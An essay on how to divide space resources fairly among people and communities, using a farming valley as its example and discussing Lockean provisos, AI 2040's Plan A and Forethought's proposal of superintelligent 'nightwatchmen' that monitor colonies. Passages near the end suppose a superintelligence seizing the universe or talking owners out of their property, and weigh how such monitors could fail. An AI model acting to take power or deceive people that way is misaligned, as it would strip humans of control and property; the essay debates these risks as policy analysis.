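| Reading | What takers must leave | What the valley can claim beyond Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilage limit only (Waldron's Locke) | Whatever they cannot use before it spoils | Only what outsiders would waste |
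| Literal proviso (Spafford) | Everything, as far as ownership goes | Nothing to own, but outsiders own nothing either |
| Nozick | Others no worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned | No galaxies, but a right not to lose its sunlight |
| Sufficiency | Enough for everyone else | About 100 megawatts, plus materials, if Earth cannot supply them |
| Mack | Others able to use their powers | Access to whatever the residents need in order to act, probably no galaxies |
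| Steiner | An equal share of the value | About 25,000 average galaxies, or payment for them |
| Otsuka | An equally advantageous share | More or less than 25,000, depending on idealized preferences |

The residents might live just as they wish under several of these readings, since farmers have little use for a galaxy, but the readings differ in how secure that life would be. A valley with nothing but its 100 megawatts depends on that supply continuing, whereas one that owns resources outsiders want has something to trade. For this reason, and because nobody made the stars, equal shares by value seem the best starting point, with sufficiency as a minimum. Equal value is hard to measure, though. Ord calculates that only about 2 billion of the reachable galaxies are close enough for anything to travel there and back. If the valley's share were spread evenly, anything could return from only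 around 2,500 of its 25,000 galaxies, and the rest would be useful only to people who left for good. The next section covers schemes for dividing space, which have to deal with such differences.

### Shares that nobody uses

Locke held that if the crops on enclosed land rotted, the land was waste and anyone else could take it. If the residents want to farm and never leave, outsiders could make the same argument for taking the residents' 25,000 idle galaxies.

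Very little spoils on a human timescale, however. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, but waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the total, or five of the valley's 25,000. Ord also notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so an untouched star keeps nearly all of its matter. The residents might have good reasons to leave their share untouched, such as saving it for their descendants or believing that people should leave the heavens alone. Those are uses of a share, even if outsiders find them foolish.

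Selling the share would put it to use, but the residents might regret it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* compares such sales with the privatization of Soviet industry, in which ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people soon had control. It proposes a ban on selling and predicts that nearly everyone would find a use for a share, such as mining it and sending the output home. A ban would protect residents from a bad deal, but it would override the current preference of anyone who wanted to sell. It would also protect children whose parents would otherwise sell everything and leave them without a share. Short leases could meet both concerns, because outsiders would pay to use the galaxies and the residents could change their minds later.

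An unused share also needs protection. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers how anyone could enforce property rights across a galaxy, and discusses imposing requirements on the probes that people send to colonize it. The residents would have no probes, so their ownership would depend on outsiders' probes leaving the share alone.

### People born after the division

Locke knew that growing families would crowd one another. He gives the example of Abraham and Lot, who agreed to separate and graze elsewhere when their herds no longer had room to feed together. In a finite universe, separating eventually stops being possible because people run out of places to go.

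If every newborn gets an equal share taken from everyone else's, the fastest-growing community ends up with nearly everything. Suppose the valley grows by 2% a year while the outside population stays at 8 billion. After 1,000 years the valley has about 4 trillion people, and its claim on the reachable universe has risen from roughly a millionth to 99.8%. AI could speed this up, and a commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* worries that people would clone themselves to collect more shares. Its author suggests counting clones as part of the person they copy, but this would not stop people from having many children.

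Alternatively, each community could keep a fixed share and provide for its own children from it. After those 1,000 years, the valley's 4 trillion people would each have at least 300 stars. The burden of large families would then fall on the parents, and outsiders would lose nothing. The children could still object that they chose neither their parents nor the size of their community. An egalitarian cannot easily dismiss this objection, because it is similar to Ben's complaint when Ann enclosed the field first.

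Equal shares for all future people would also bring back the regress. If there is no limit to how many people might be born, taking even a small amount now might not leave an equal share for each of them. A workable rule has to end the regress at some point. It could fix the communities' shares at the division, guarantee every later person enough to live on, and hold back some resources in case the first division turns out to be unfair. Little would be lost by holding them back, because galaxies move out of reach slowly.

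### Whether refusing idealized rule should cost a share

Outsiders might argue that the valley's residents should get less because they have chosen to live by their current preferences and would waste on mistakes what others would use wisely. The outsiders could add that because resources are scarce, taking them affects others, so under the two-part rule idealized preferences should decide who gets them.

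A person's claim doesn't depend on wisdom under any of the readings. People have a share because they need to live, because they have powers to exercise, or because nobody has a better title to the stars than they do. Two of these reasons clearly apply to a foolish person as much as to a wise one, and the foolish person may need the protection more. Dividing the stock according to outsiders' idealized preferences would also make the outsiders judges in their own case, much as Ann would be if she could decide how to divide the field.

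A smaller share would also penalize residents for staying in the valley. If each resident had to give up 2.5 galaxies to stay, the penalty for living by their own wishes would be so enormous that it would come close to a ban, like the deterrent tax on alcohol that Mill discussed. The farmers might not mind, since they don't want galaxies, but the penalty would also fall on their children, who might want them.

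Residents can still end up worse off for refusing idealized rule. Locke says that someone who has equally good resources left to improve should not meddle with what another person's labour has already improved. The valley's claim is to raw resources, so it has no automatic right to the ships, medicines and cities that outsiders build with theirs. If residents decline a superintelligence's help and get much less out of a galaxy than outsiders do, nobody has taken anything from them. Outsiders may also forbid particular uses, such as turning a star into a weapon, but such a ban applies to any owner and does not reduce what the residents own.

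## Proposals for dividing space among people and communities

Equal shares would entitle the valley to 25,000 galaxies, but no current law recognizes such a claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or in any other way. The treaty also requires countries to authorize and supervise what their companies and citizens do in space, so most space lawyers think a private person cannot claim a planet either.

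### Owning the ice but not the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty does not say who owns ice mined from the Moon. One reading is that mining appropriates the ground by use, which the treaty forbids. Another is that mining resembles fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the water. The United States adopted the second reading in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020 and dozens more have since joined, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation.

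The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, describes the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international body to manage their use. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of training notes for lawyers, points out that no major spacefaring state has ratified it. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) concludes that a country claiming mining rights on the Moon would have a weak legal basis, and asks the United Nations to set up a process for settling rival claims. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, proposes a conference of the parties, where the treaty's members would meet.

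The comparison with fishing fails at the scale of planets and stars. The sea remains after a crew lands its catch, but taking a planet apart for its metal leaves nothing for the ban on appropriation to protect. If extraction is always allowed, whoever arrives first can use up a star without claiming to own it, but if extraction counts as appropriation, nobody may use the star at all. The treaty sets no limit between these extremes, and any country can leave it on a year's notice.

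### Claims for everyone, with a right to sell

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) goes far beyond existing law. The group, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, published this one in July as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people might divide the universe. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers.

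The reply on permanent inequality that the previous section discussed, which appeared the same month, reports four features of the scheme:

- Everyone receives a claim to resources in space and can trade it for assets on Earth.
- The supplement considers a waiting period before people may sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically.
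- The supplement also considers releasing resources in stages, such as 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

Sales could quickly undo an equal division. Suppose the richest 1% of people, or 80 million, offer $200 trillion for half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Each of the 4 billion sellers gets $50,000 for 2.5 galaxies, and the buyers end up with about 127 galaxies each. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that so many people would sell. Buyers could offer only what Earth contains, and even people with little interest in space might want more than that for their share of everything beyond it. In the scenario, governments also pay everyone a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would be desperate to sell.

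The valley's residents might be among the exceptions. If they stayed out of the AI economy and went without its dividend, they would be poor but own galaxies they had no plans to visit. A waiting period would help them if the danger was selling before anyone knew what a galaxy was worth, but it wouldn't help a family that was still poor when the period ended.

The reply's author thinks the portion for altruists would be unusually easy to game. If judges recognized 20 million altruists, each would get 100 of the 2 billion galaxies set aside for them, while an equal division of the remaining 90% would give everybody 2.25. With so much at stake, people would study whatever the judges measured and do that, whether or not it helped anyone. The scheme would also make the size of a person's share depend on how the judges viewed her life, and a community that wanted to live by its current preferences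 would have good reason to fear their idea of altruism.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The reply's main objection is that people with fewer galaxies would die sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AI overtook humans. The author accepts that they would still live for an extremely long time and be rich by today's standards. But people in rich countries still die of poverty, from rationed medicine or untreated illness, even though famine and plague no longer kill them. The author expects this to continue in a milder form.

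The author also worries that anyone who expects the division to freeze existing wealth has a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to resist safety measures that might delay the payout. According to the reply, the supplement recognizes a similar danger, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

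The reply's first remedy, the ban on selling, would make shares inalienable, so people also couldn't borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Governments already treat some things this way. People cannot sell their organs in most countries, sign away their Social Security benefits in the United States or sell themselves into slavery.

A ban on selling galaxies would prevent trades that both sides want. A resident who believes that people should leave the heavens alone might gladly exchange her 2.5 galaxies for the farm next door. The comparison with slavery depends on her selling her own future, which she would be doing only if she wanted to live for something like a billion years rather than an ordinary human lifetime. A sale between willing, informed adults is also self-regarding on Mill's definition, so the harm principle gives no reason to stop it for her sake.

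A better argument for restricting sales is that they could harm other people. A few people who had bought most of the galaxies could use that wealth to write the laws or overpower their neighbours, including neighbours who had sold nothing. Because this danger comes from the size of the buyers' holdings, a ceiling on how much anyone may own would address it more directly than a ban on selling. With a ceiling of 25 galaxies, the resident could still trade her share for the farm, and ownership of the reachable universe would be spread across at least 800 million people.

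Both a ceiling on holdings and inalienable shares would need policing. A rich buyer could evade a ceiling by putting galaxies in his friends' names. He could also get around inalienability by paying an owner to name him as her heir, since the rules must let shares pass to somebody when she dies.

### Dividing the universe one shell at a time

The reply's second remedy is to leave most of the universe undivided. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and assign each further shell, also 1,000 light years thick, through some later competition or civic process. About ten million stars lie within 1,000 light years, or one for every 800 people, so an equal share for the valley would be about a dozen stars instead of 25,000 galaxies. If the rules of one round turned out badly, people would have time to change them before the next, because even a ship travelling at nearly the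 speed of light would need 1,000 years to cross each shell.

The valley would do poorly in most of these later rounds. Its residents would lose any contest of skill against people with a superintelligence's help, and they would have 10,000 votes among billions in any election. The reply addresses part of this problem by proposing to adjust later rounds for advantages people bought with resources from earlier ones. The simplest adjustment would be to guarantee every community a minimum share of each shell.

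Copying would distort the later rounds as well, since someone who had made 999 copies of herself could collect 1,000 shares or cast 1,000 votes. Counting copies as part of the original person, as the author suggests, works for recent copies. But after 500 years apart, two copies might have no more in common than siblings, and one of them could fairly object to having no claim of her own. If communities had fixed shares, an option the previous section considered, outsiders would not have to decide which copies count as the same person.

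### The risk of dividing too early

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that divided the non-Christian world between them. Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia, and the two countries had no maps of the lands they were dividing. They gave the people who lived there no say. Brazilians speak Portuguese today largely because of that line.

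People who divided the universe now would know even less about what they were dividing. They would not know how many galaxies are within reach, what a galaxy could be used for, or who should have a claim. If conscious digital minds one day outnumber humans a million to one, they might see a division among 8 billion humans the way the peoples of the Americas see the treaty of 1494. *How to make the future better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

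Waiting also has risks, because if nobody owns anything, whoever launches first may get the most. Forethought describes how rivals in such a race could use up much of what they were racing for by spending a star's energy on pushing more probes ever closer to the speed of light. How much they would waste is unclear, since it depends on how quickly anyone could harvest a star. Agreeing early also helps because people who do not yet know whether their country or company will win the race have a selfish reason to accept equal shares, which the eventual winner will not have.

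These considerations support settling some questions early and others late. Governments could agree soon that nobody may launch a probe to take possession of another star system, and that every living person has some claim to space. They could decide who gets which part later, since by Ord's figures even a million years of delay would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach.

### Whether any claim would survive

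*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise of all these schemes, that property rights would survive the arrival of a superintelligence. It argues that these rights are entries in government databases and last only while someone with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A superintelligence would be stronger than any owner, court or state, so it could keep the universe for itself. An AI that respected the letter of the law could persuade people to sign everything away. Several AIs might recognize one another's property to avoid a damaging fight, but that would give them no reason to recognize ours. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

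*Dos Capital* lists what must be true for today's investors to end up owning galaxies. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly when AIs can outthink them, and everyone must respect private property forever, however large the holdings become.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about existing institutions. Marx also lived at the start of a radical economic change, and he predicted a crisis that only the end of capitalism could resolve. LawAI argues that he was wrong because property rights, free contracts and democracy steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes, leaving wages far higher and power more widely spread. But those countries needed their workers, and Alexander's earlier post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that cheap AI labour would remove a major force pushing governments to serve their citizens.

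In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander argues that property might survive. He agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned. But he thinks a successfully aligned AI might follow its developer's published instructions to obey the law and serve its users, much as companies intend now. The existing order could then continue, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Another participant replies that companies wrote these instructions for chatbots, and that training a model on them gives little assurance about what it would do if it could take over.

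This dispute matters less for equal shares than for shares bought with existing wealth. An AI that cared about humanity might well cancel a billionaire's claim to a million galaxies, since that claim depends on who happened to hold which stocks in which year. It would have no such reason to cancel an equal division. If a superintelligence could talk people out of their property, that is another reason to restrict sales, at least when the buyer is an AI or has one negotiating for them.

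### Live and let live, or extrapolated volition

Under Plan A, each owner could use their share however they liked, subject to a few universal rules such as bans on torture and slavery, which the next section examines. The commenter who doubted that people would sell also objected to this freedom. The commenter wrote that about a quarter of the world's people are Muslim and many others are fundamentalists of other kinds or secular fanatics, so the plan would give large parts of the universe to dogmatic groups. It is plainly wrong to treat all Muslims as dogmatic, but the objection still applies if some large groups are.

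A defender of the plan replied that the most obvious alternative to liberal division is an all-out contest over whose values will fill the universe. People once fought constantly over religion, each side convinced that the other's victory would be a disaster, and agreeing to tolerate each other worked better than most other deals they tried. The defender also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. Over a far longer future, it would hardly matter which culture first settled a galaxy.

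The objector disputed the first claim by pointing to Afghanistan, where the result was terrible for women when American forces withdrew and left the country to its new rulers. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about the philosophical problems of AI, challenged the second claim, arguing that believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful and might compete to prove their devotion by doing so. The defender thought few people would be both orthodox and far-sighted enough to freeze their beliefs on purpose. Dai answered that it would take no foresight, because among billions of believers somebody would try it and others would copy them.

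Dai's argument seems stronger. Dogmas have softened because children met other ideas, leaders died and evidence accumulated, and a capable AI could guard a community against all three. The defender suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up, but a well-informed believer could still lock in her creed under that rule.

When asked for an alternative, one participant named coherent extrapolated volition and was dismayed that people now rarely mention it. The defender agreed that it deserved more discussion but wanted a plan that an ordinary intelligent reader could understand in a paragraph and recognize as fair. The defender's preferred version of extrapolation is more cautious than Yudkowsky's. The AI would do what a person's future selves would do if they were trying to help her as she is now, and only where many simulated futures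 agreed. It would not adopt the values of her remote future self.

Another question in the thread was why the scenario's delegates don't have their AIs solve moral philosophy first and divide the universe afterwards, since AIs wise enough to define torture might soon be wise enough to describe an ideal civilization. One of the scenario's creators largely agreed, saying that it would basically be right to hand such questions to the AIs if they were competent enough, but that making them so might be very hard. The creator added that the team had described a particular division mainly to make the future concrete.

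The defender assumes that once a community in a distant galaxy meets certain minimum standards, its way of life concerns only its members, while the objector assumes that it concerns everyone, for two reasons that need separate answers. The first is that a community may have victims, as Afghanistan does. The harm principle already covers these victims, however far away they are.

The objector's second reason is the loss of "otherwise-possible value". Suppose settlers spend a billion years repeating the same rituals in a galaxy that could have held far richer lives. If they are content and free to leave, it is hard to say whom they harm, since outsiders have galaxies of their own and the people who might have lived those richer lives never exist. The complaint resembles the shopkeeper's wish that nobody ate pork, on a vastly larger scale. The objector could answer that nobody made the galaxy,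 whereas someone made the dinner, so giving the galaxy to the settlers is a collective decision that ought to take its best use into account. That is a fair point about how to divide resources, but it gives outsiders no right to interfere once the settlers have their share.

Allowing sales would give the objector a peaceful remedy. People who care deeply about what happens in remote galaxies could buy those galaxies from people who don't, or pay the settlers to use them differently. Another drawback of making shares inalienable is that it would rule out these purchases.

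Staged release would let people try the liberal division before committing everything to it. If the first stage covered 10% of the galaxies, the valley would get 2,500 of them, and each resident would have at least 12.5 billion stars. People could leave the rest undivided until they knew whether creeds had softened or become fixed, and until they could judge how well an AI extrapolates people's wishes. But if idealized preferences decided the later stages, the residents might get nothing more, because the AI could conclude that wiser versions of them would have given their share to somebody else. The first agreement would need to guarantee them a minimum share of every stage.

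## Harm inside a protected domain and catastrophic harm from it

Owning a valley or a galaxy does not make everything that happens there the owners' business alone. They may harm others who live there, such as children or animals, and with powerful enough technology they could kill people very far away.

### Why a community is not one large person

Mill extends liberty from individuals to groups. He says any number of people may "regulate by mutual agreement" whatever concerns them jointly and nobody else, which is a strict condition. When the woman by the river drinks too much, she gets the headache herself. But if 5,000 of the valley's adults vote to ban music and 2,000 vote against, the majority decides for the minority, so the ban is other-regarding even though nobody beyond the ridge notices it.

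The protected domain should therefore belong to each resident, and the community should have only the powers that its members give it. People who join a silent monastery agree to the silence, but dissenters born in the valley never agreed to its rules. The usual remedy is a right to leave, which Mill made a condition of not interfering with the Mormons, but this right can be of little use to someone who would leave with nothing. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a colony of Hutterites, a religious group that holds property in common, could take no share of the colony's assets. If the valley owned everything jointly, a dissenter might likewise have to choose between obedience and poverty. She needs a share that she can take with her, a place that will accept her, and the knowledge that such a place exists.

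### Children

Children can't use a right to leave, and Mill did not want their current wishes to rule. He thought people who still need care "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury". An adult usually knows her own circumstances and can learn from her mistakes, but a two-year-old who wants to drink bleach can do neither.

This exception limits the child's freedom, but it doesn't make the child her parents' private business. Mill complained that people treat a man's children as if they were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". He wanted the state to require education and hold public examinations, starting with a test of whether the child could read, and to fine fathers whose children failed. Parents could choose the school. On disputed subjects such as religion, the examiners would ask only what various people believed and why.

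Communities much like the valley have resisted even this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because high school threatened their way of life. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the children's freedom was also at stake and the Court had heard from only one of them. Feinberg discussed the case in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) and argued that children have some rights "in trust", meaning that adults must not close off choices the children will be entitled to make as adults.

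No upbringing can keep every option open. A child who spends her mornings on the violin will not become a gymnast, and every upbringing favours some beliefs over others. As a workable minimum, each child in the valley would learn enough to live elsewhere, find out that other ways of life exist, and be able to leave as an adult. The residents could still teach their creed as the truth. Their current preferences would rule their own lives but could not override this minimum for their children.

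### Animals and created minds

In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill wrote that the reasons for legal intervention on behalf of children apply "not less strongly" to animals, and that punishing cruelty to them does not interfere in anyone's private life. So if the valley's pigs suffer, they count as others under the harm principle, and the residents must justify what they do to them.

A farmer might reply that he has not made his pigs worse off, because they would not exist if he didn't raise them for meat. This argument raises the problem of baselines again, and it would also excuse parents who had a child in order to enslave her. We should instead ask what a creator owes the beings he creates, which is at least a life not dominated by suffering. Pigs that lived outdoors and died painlessly might have such a life, though people disagree about whether killing them would still wrong them.

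The same question arises for digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. Suppose a man in the valley runs 1,000 simulated people on a computer in his cellar and torments them for fun. The machine is quiet and he pays for the electricity. If the simulated people can suffer, he is torturing 1,000 victims, and owning the computer no more entitles him to do it than owning a house entitles him to torture his guests. If they feel nothing, he is playing a cruel video game, and his neighbours' disgust is no reason to stop him. Whether his behaviour is self-regarding or other-regarding therefore depends on whether the simulated people can suffer, which nobody yet knows how to establish.

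Asking the simulated people would not settle it. A program can print "I am in agony" without feeling anything, and the man could design a mind that suffers but insists it is happy to go on. Consent protects adults because their wishes are at least partly their own. If a designer writes another mind's preferences, following them only carries out what the designer wanted. In the discussion that follows *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the reply to Plan A, the reply's author suggests a milder version of the problem, that forcibly aligning one's offspring with oneself could violate their rights.

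When it is uncertain whether programs can suffer, one option is to weigh the possible victims by the chance that they can feel. If there is a 1% chance that a program suffers and the man runs ten million copies, the expected number of victims is 100,000. But with enough copies, this method could rule out almost any software, including programs with only a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling anything. A better rule would also take into account how much the restricted person would lose. The man in the cellar loses very little if he has to stop. A researcher who simulates part of a brain to find a cure for dementia would lose much more, and might reasonably continue with safeguards.

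A superintelligence might discover which systems can suffer, but the residents could not easily check its answer, and whoever gives the answer decides which computers are private. The restriction should also apply outside the valley, because an AI working out people's idealized preferences might simulate those people in such detail that the simulations could suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

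### Three dangers to the rest of the universe

A community that harms none of its own members could still endanger everyone else. In its August 2026 proposal, Forethought considers a future of "galactic anarchy", in which settlers set up whatever societies they like with no government above them. It grants that defence may be easier than attack in space, so each star system could govern itself without much fear of conquest. Even then, a single rogue star system could impose three enormous spillovers on the others.

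One is the wasteful race for resources that the previous section described. Forethought adds that such a race could favour "locust" values, because groups that cared only about acquiring and consuming more would spread fastest.

Another is technology that destroys other systems. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a powerful enough experiment might tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread at about the speed of light, destroying every particle it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay. In a footnote, Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that someone with the most advanced technology possible could trigger it on purpose. That is one person's guess about unsettled physics, but even a much smaller chance would be alarming.

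The last is suffering on a scale far beyond today's factory farms. Unlike the other two, it might not harm outsiders at all, because the victims would be the settlers' own creations, like the people in the cellar computer.

Forethought argues that with so many star systems drifting apart culturally, some would almost certainly go wrong. If a billion systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of creating vast suffering, we should expect about 1,000 to do so. Forethought notes that the argument doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because if physics rules it out, no number of reckless settlers could cause it.

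### Why punishment would come too late

Governments on Earth mostly let people act and punish harm afterwards, which depends on news travelling quickly. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. Light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 2.5 million years to reach us. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would probably prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to others.

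Vacuum decay would leave nobody to punish, and it would give no useful warning because light from the event would arrive at almost the same moment as the destruction. Victims of cruelty inside a system would have suffered for ages before outsiders learned anything, and the defences that keep peaceful systems safe would also keep rescuers out.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's solution is to send the enforcement along with the settlers. It develops a passing suggestion in Plan A's supplement on space governance, and takes its name from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects property, enforces contracts, defends people against aggressors and does nothing else. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would enforce a code with three requirements:

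- Respect other people's property rights.
- Do not destroy the universe.
- Do not create astronomical suffering.

To keep its power, the nightwatchman would monitor the colony's industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either supported it or could not interfere with it. Every probe that left would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and obey rules against racing. The nightwatchman would also need to inspect how people used their computers, because a computer running many suffering minds might look like any other from the outside.

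Settlers could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce their contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to create pure pleasure, which Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. Without a nightwatchman, Andy could cheat, and Earl would keep creating pleasure for two million years before he found out. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods, though Forethought is less sure about that.

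Forethought wants nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, is far below one. There are at least 10²¹ stars within reach. If each had its own nightwatchman, keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would mean that each could have no more than a one-in-10²³ chance of ever failing. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could make this possible. Verification can prove that software meets its specification, but somebody still has to define "astronomical suffering" correctly in that specification.

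### What Forethought concedes

The nightwatchmen could lock in a bad code for as long as they last. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress. Rogue settlers would find loopholes in a code that was too narrow, and could rewrite one that was too easy to change. Forethought therefore suggests delaying the probes until people have reflected carefully, and allowing legitimate authorities to send updates, for example after a vote to add a new prohibition.

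This last idea is as worrying for the valley as lock-in. Eight billion outsiders could vote to ban pork because they disapprove of it, and the nightwatchman would then enforce the ban with irresistible force. The founders could prevent this by allowing new prohibitions only against newly discovered dangers or harm to victims. But that limit would have to be hard to change, so some lock-in is unavoidable if the code is to protect minorities.

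Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that somebody eventually exploits. With one design, there is a 1% chance that protection fails everywhere. With 100 independent designs, each guarding a hundredth of the systems, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%, though a failure would probably affect only a small part of them. Using many designs is therefore safer against suffering, which stays where it starts, but riskier against vacuum decay, because a single failure could destroy the other systems too. Forethought acknowledges this conflict between diversity and security but does not resolve it.

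The third drawback is surveillance, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy however narrow its purpose. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Most lives might come after that point, in which case most people would never live under surveillance. But Forethought admits that the victims of a cruel community would then have no protection.

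Forethought defends the proposal as close to the least lock-in that would prevent catastrophe, compared with filling the universe with identical pleasure or letting a wise AI make every important decision. But it would probably oppose the nightwatchmen without a strong guarantee that they would enforce only the narrow code. It wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. This danger could grow, since according to *How to make the future better*, even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour.

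### Torture, slavery and indoctrination

Plan A's bans on torture and slavery protect different people from Forethought's code, as a few cases show:

| Case | Forethought's code | Plan A's two bans |
|---|---|---|
| A settler tortures one prisoner | Allowed, because the suffering is not astronomical | Forbidden |
| A settler runs trillions of tormented digital minds | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the minds count as victims |
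| Scientists risk triggering vacuum decay | Forbidden | Not covered |
| A sect keeps its children from learning that anyone lives differently | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Forethought deliberately leaves out the single prisoner because it wants the nightwatchman to act only against galactic-scale harms. That makes sense for a rule about spillovers, but the prisoner's suffering is no less serious when he is the only victim. A protected domain needs both Plan A's bans, which deal with victims inside it, and the code, most of which deals with danger to people outside.

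The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who feared dogmatic settlers thought the bans on torture and slavery were nowhere near sufficient and not particularly well defined. Some torture is easy to recognize, but it is unclear whether a painful initiation counts if a 15-year-old says she wants it. Slavery is even harder to recognize when a community designs digital servants who love their work. Mill held that a person cannot sell himself into slavery because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good, but a designed servant never had any freedom to give up.

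The plan's defender replied that a right to leave might be added to the rules, but conceded that a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define. The defender also hoped that dogmas would fade over a long future, but that would not help a child who grows up in its first century.

A ban on indoctrination would be dangerous if it required the nightwatchman to judge doctrines, since nearly every community thinks some other community brainwashes its children. The minimum suggested above for the valley's children avoids this, because an inspector can check whether a child has heard of other ways of life without deciding whether her religion is true. The rule should also forbid altering a child's mind so that she could never change her views. A community could still meet both requirements while making the outside world sound terrifying, so the rule would stop only the worst indoctrination.

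### How much monitoring self-government can bear

Forethought hopes that the nightwatchman would have to monitor only large industrial facilities. It contrasts this with Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that everyone would wear so that a monitoring centre could see and hear what they did. Monitoring only factories would not intrude on ordinary life, but it would miss a pathogen bred in a shed or 1,000 digital minds run in a cellar. The smaller the equipment needed to do serious harm, the further monitoring has to reach into people's homes.

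Communities could reduce the monitoring by giving up dangerous equipment. If the valley's farmers had no computers able to run a mind and no machines able to build a pathogen, the nightwatchman would only have to check that none came in. A settlement that wanted a computer the size of a moon would have to accept inspection of what it ran. This seems fair, because the intrusion would depend on how much harm a community could do rather than on how strange outsiders found its customs. However, people who love technology would have to give up more privacy.

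Monitoring can also reveal less than a human inspection would. Forethought uses the term "structured transparency" for designing a check to answer one question and disclose nothing else. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives does roughly this, since the guards learn nothing about the letters inside. A nightwatchman could examine every program in the valley and report only the forbidden ones. Forethought would also be stricter where the danger is greater, tolerating some tax evasion but no gap in the defence against vacuum decay.

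Even a very accurate check makes mistakes if it runs often enough. Suppose the nightwatchman checks each of the valley's 4,000 households every day and wrongly raises the alarm once in 100,000 checks. It would accuse about 15 innocent households a year. The residents might accept that to stop a pathogen if each alarm led only to a closer look. They would have good reason to refuse if each alarm led to a raid, or if the rule were minor.

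A domain can remain self-governing under a good deal of monitoring if the residents still make every decision the code leaves to them and nobody can use what the nightwatchman learns for anything except enforcing the code. The residents would lose some privacy and, knowing they were watched, might behave more cautiously than the rules require. But if the nightwatchman could pass on what it saw to outsiders who disliked their way of life, or hint at what it wanted them to do, the residents would no longer really be deciding for themselves.

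The residents would also need some way to check the nightwatchman's limits before it crossed the ridge. Once in place, it would be stronger than they were, and they could not remove it. Any guarantee would have to come from tests and proofs that AIs of the residents' own choosing could examine beforehand.

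## Assigning decisions by how far their effects reach

The nightwatchman's code covers dangers to everyone, and a protected domain covers choices that concern only the chooser. Most public decisions fall in between. The valley's mosquitoes bother the residents and the next town but nobody on another continent, and the flood wall matters to a few households along the river. A designer could assign each decision to the group it affects, instead of drawing a single line between private and public choices. A resident would choose her own books, the riverside households would decide about flood walls, and everyone would have a say about pathogens.

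### Borders that fit the benefits

*The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (Olson, 1969) applied this idea to governments. Fiscal equivalence means that the people who benefit from a public service are the same people who pay for and control it. If the benefits reach beyond a government's borders, it disregards what outsiders gain and provides too little of the service, as *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* explains.

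A border can also be too wide. Suppose a dyke would cost $100,000 and be worth $20,000 to each of ten riverside households. If all 4,000 households in the valley voted on it and shared the cost, each would pay $25, and the 3,990 that would gain nothing might vote no. If the ten households decided and paid on their own, each would gladly pay $10,000.

### Local choice against a uniform rule

The economist Wallace Oates's decentralization theorem, from *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), concerns services that cost the same whether local or central government provides them and have no effects outside the district. For such services, letting each district choose its own amount is at least as efficient as imposing any single amount on every district.

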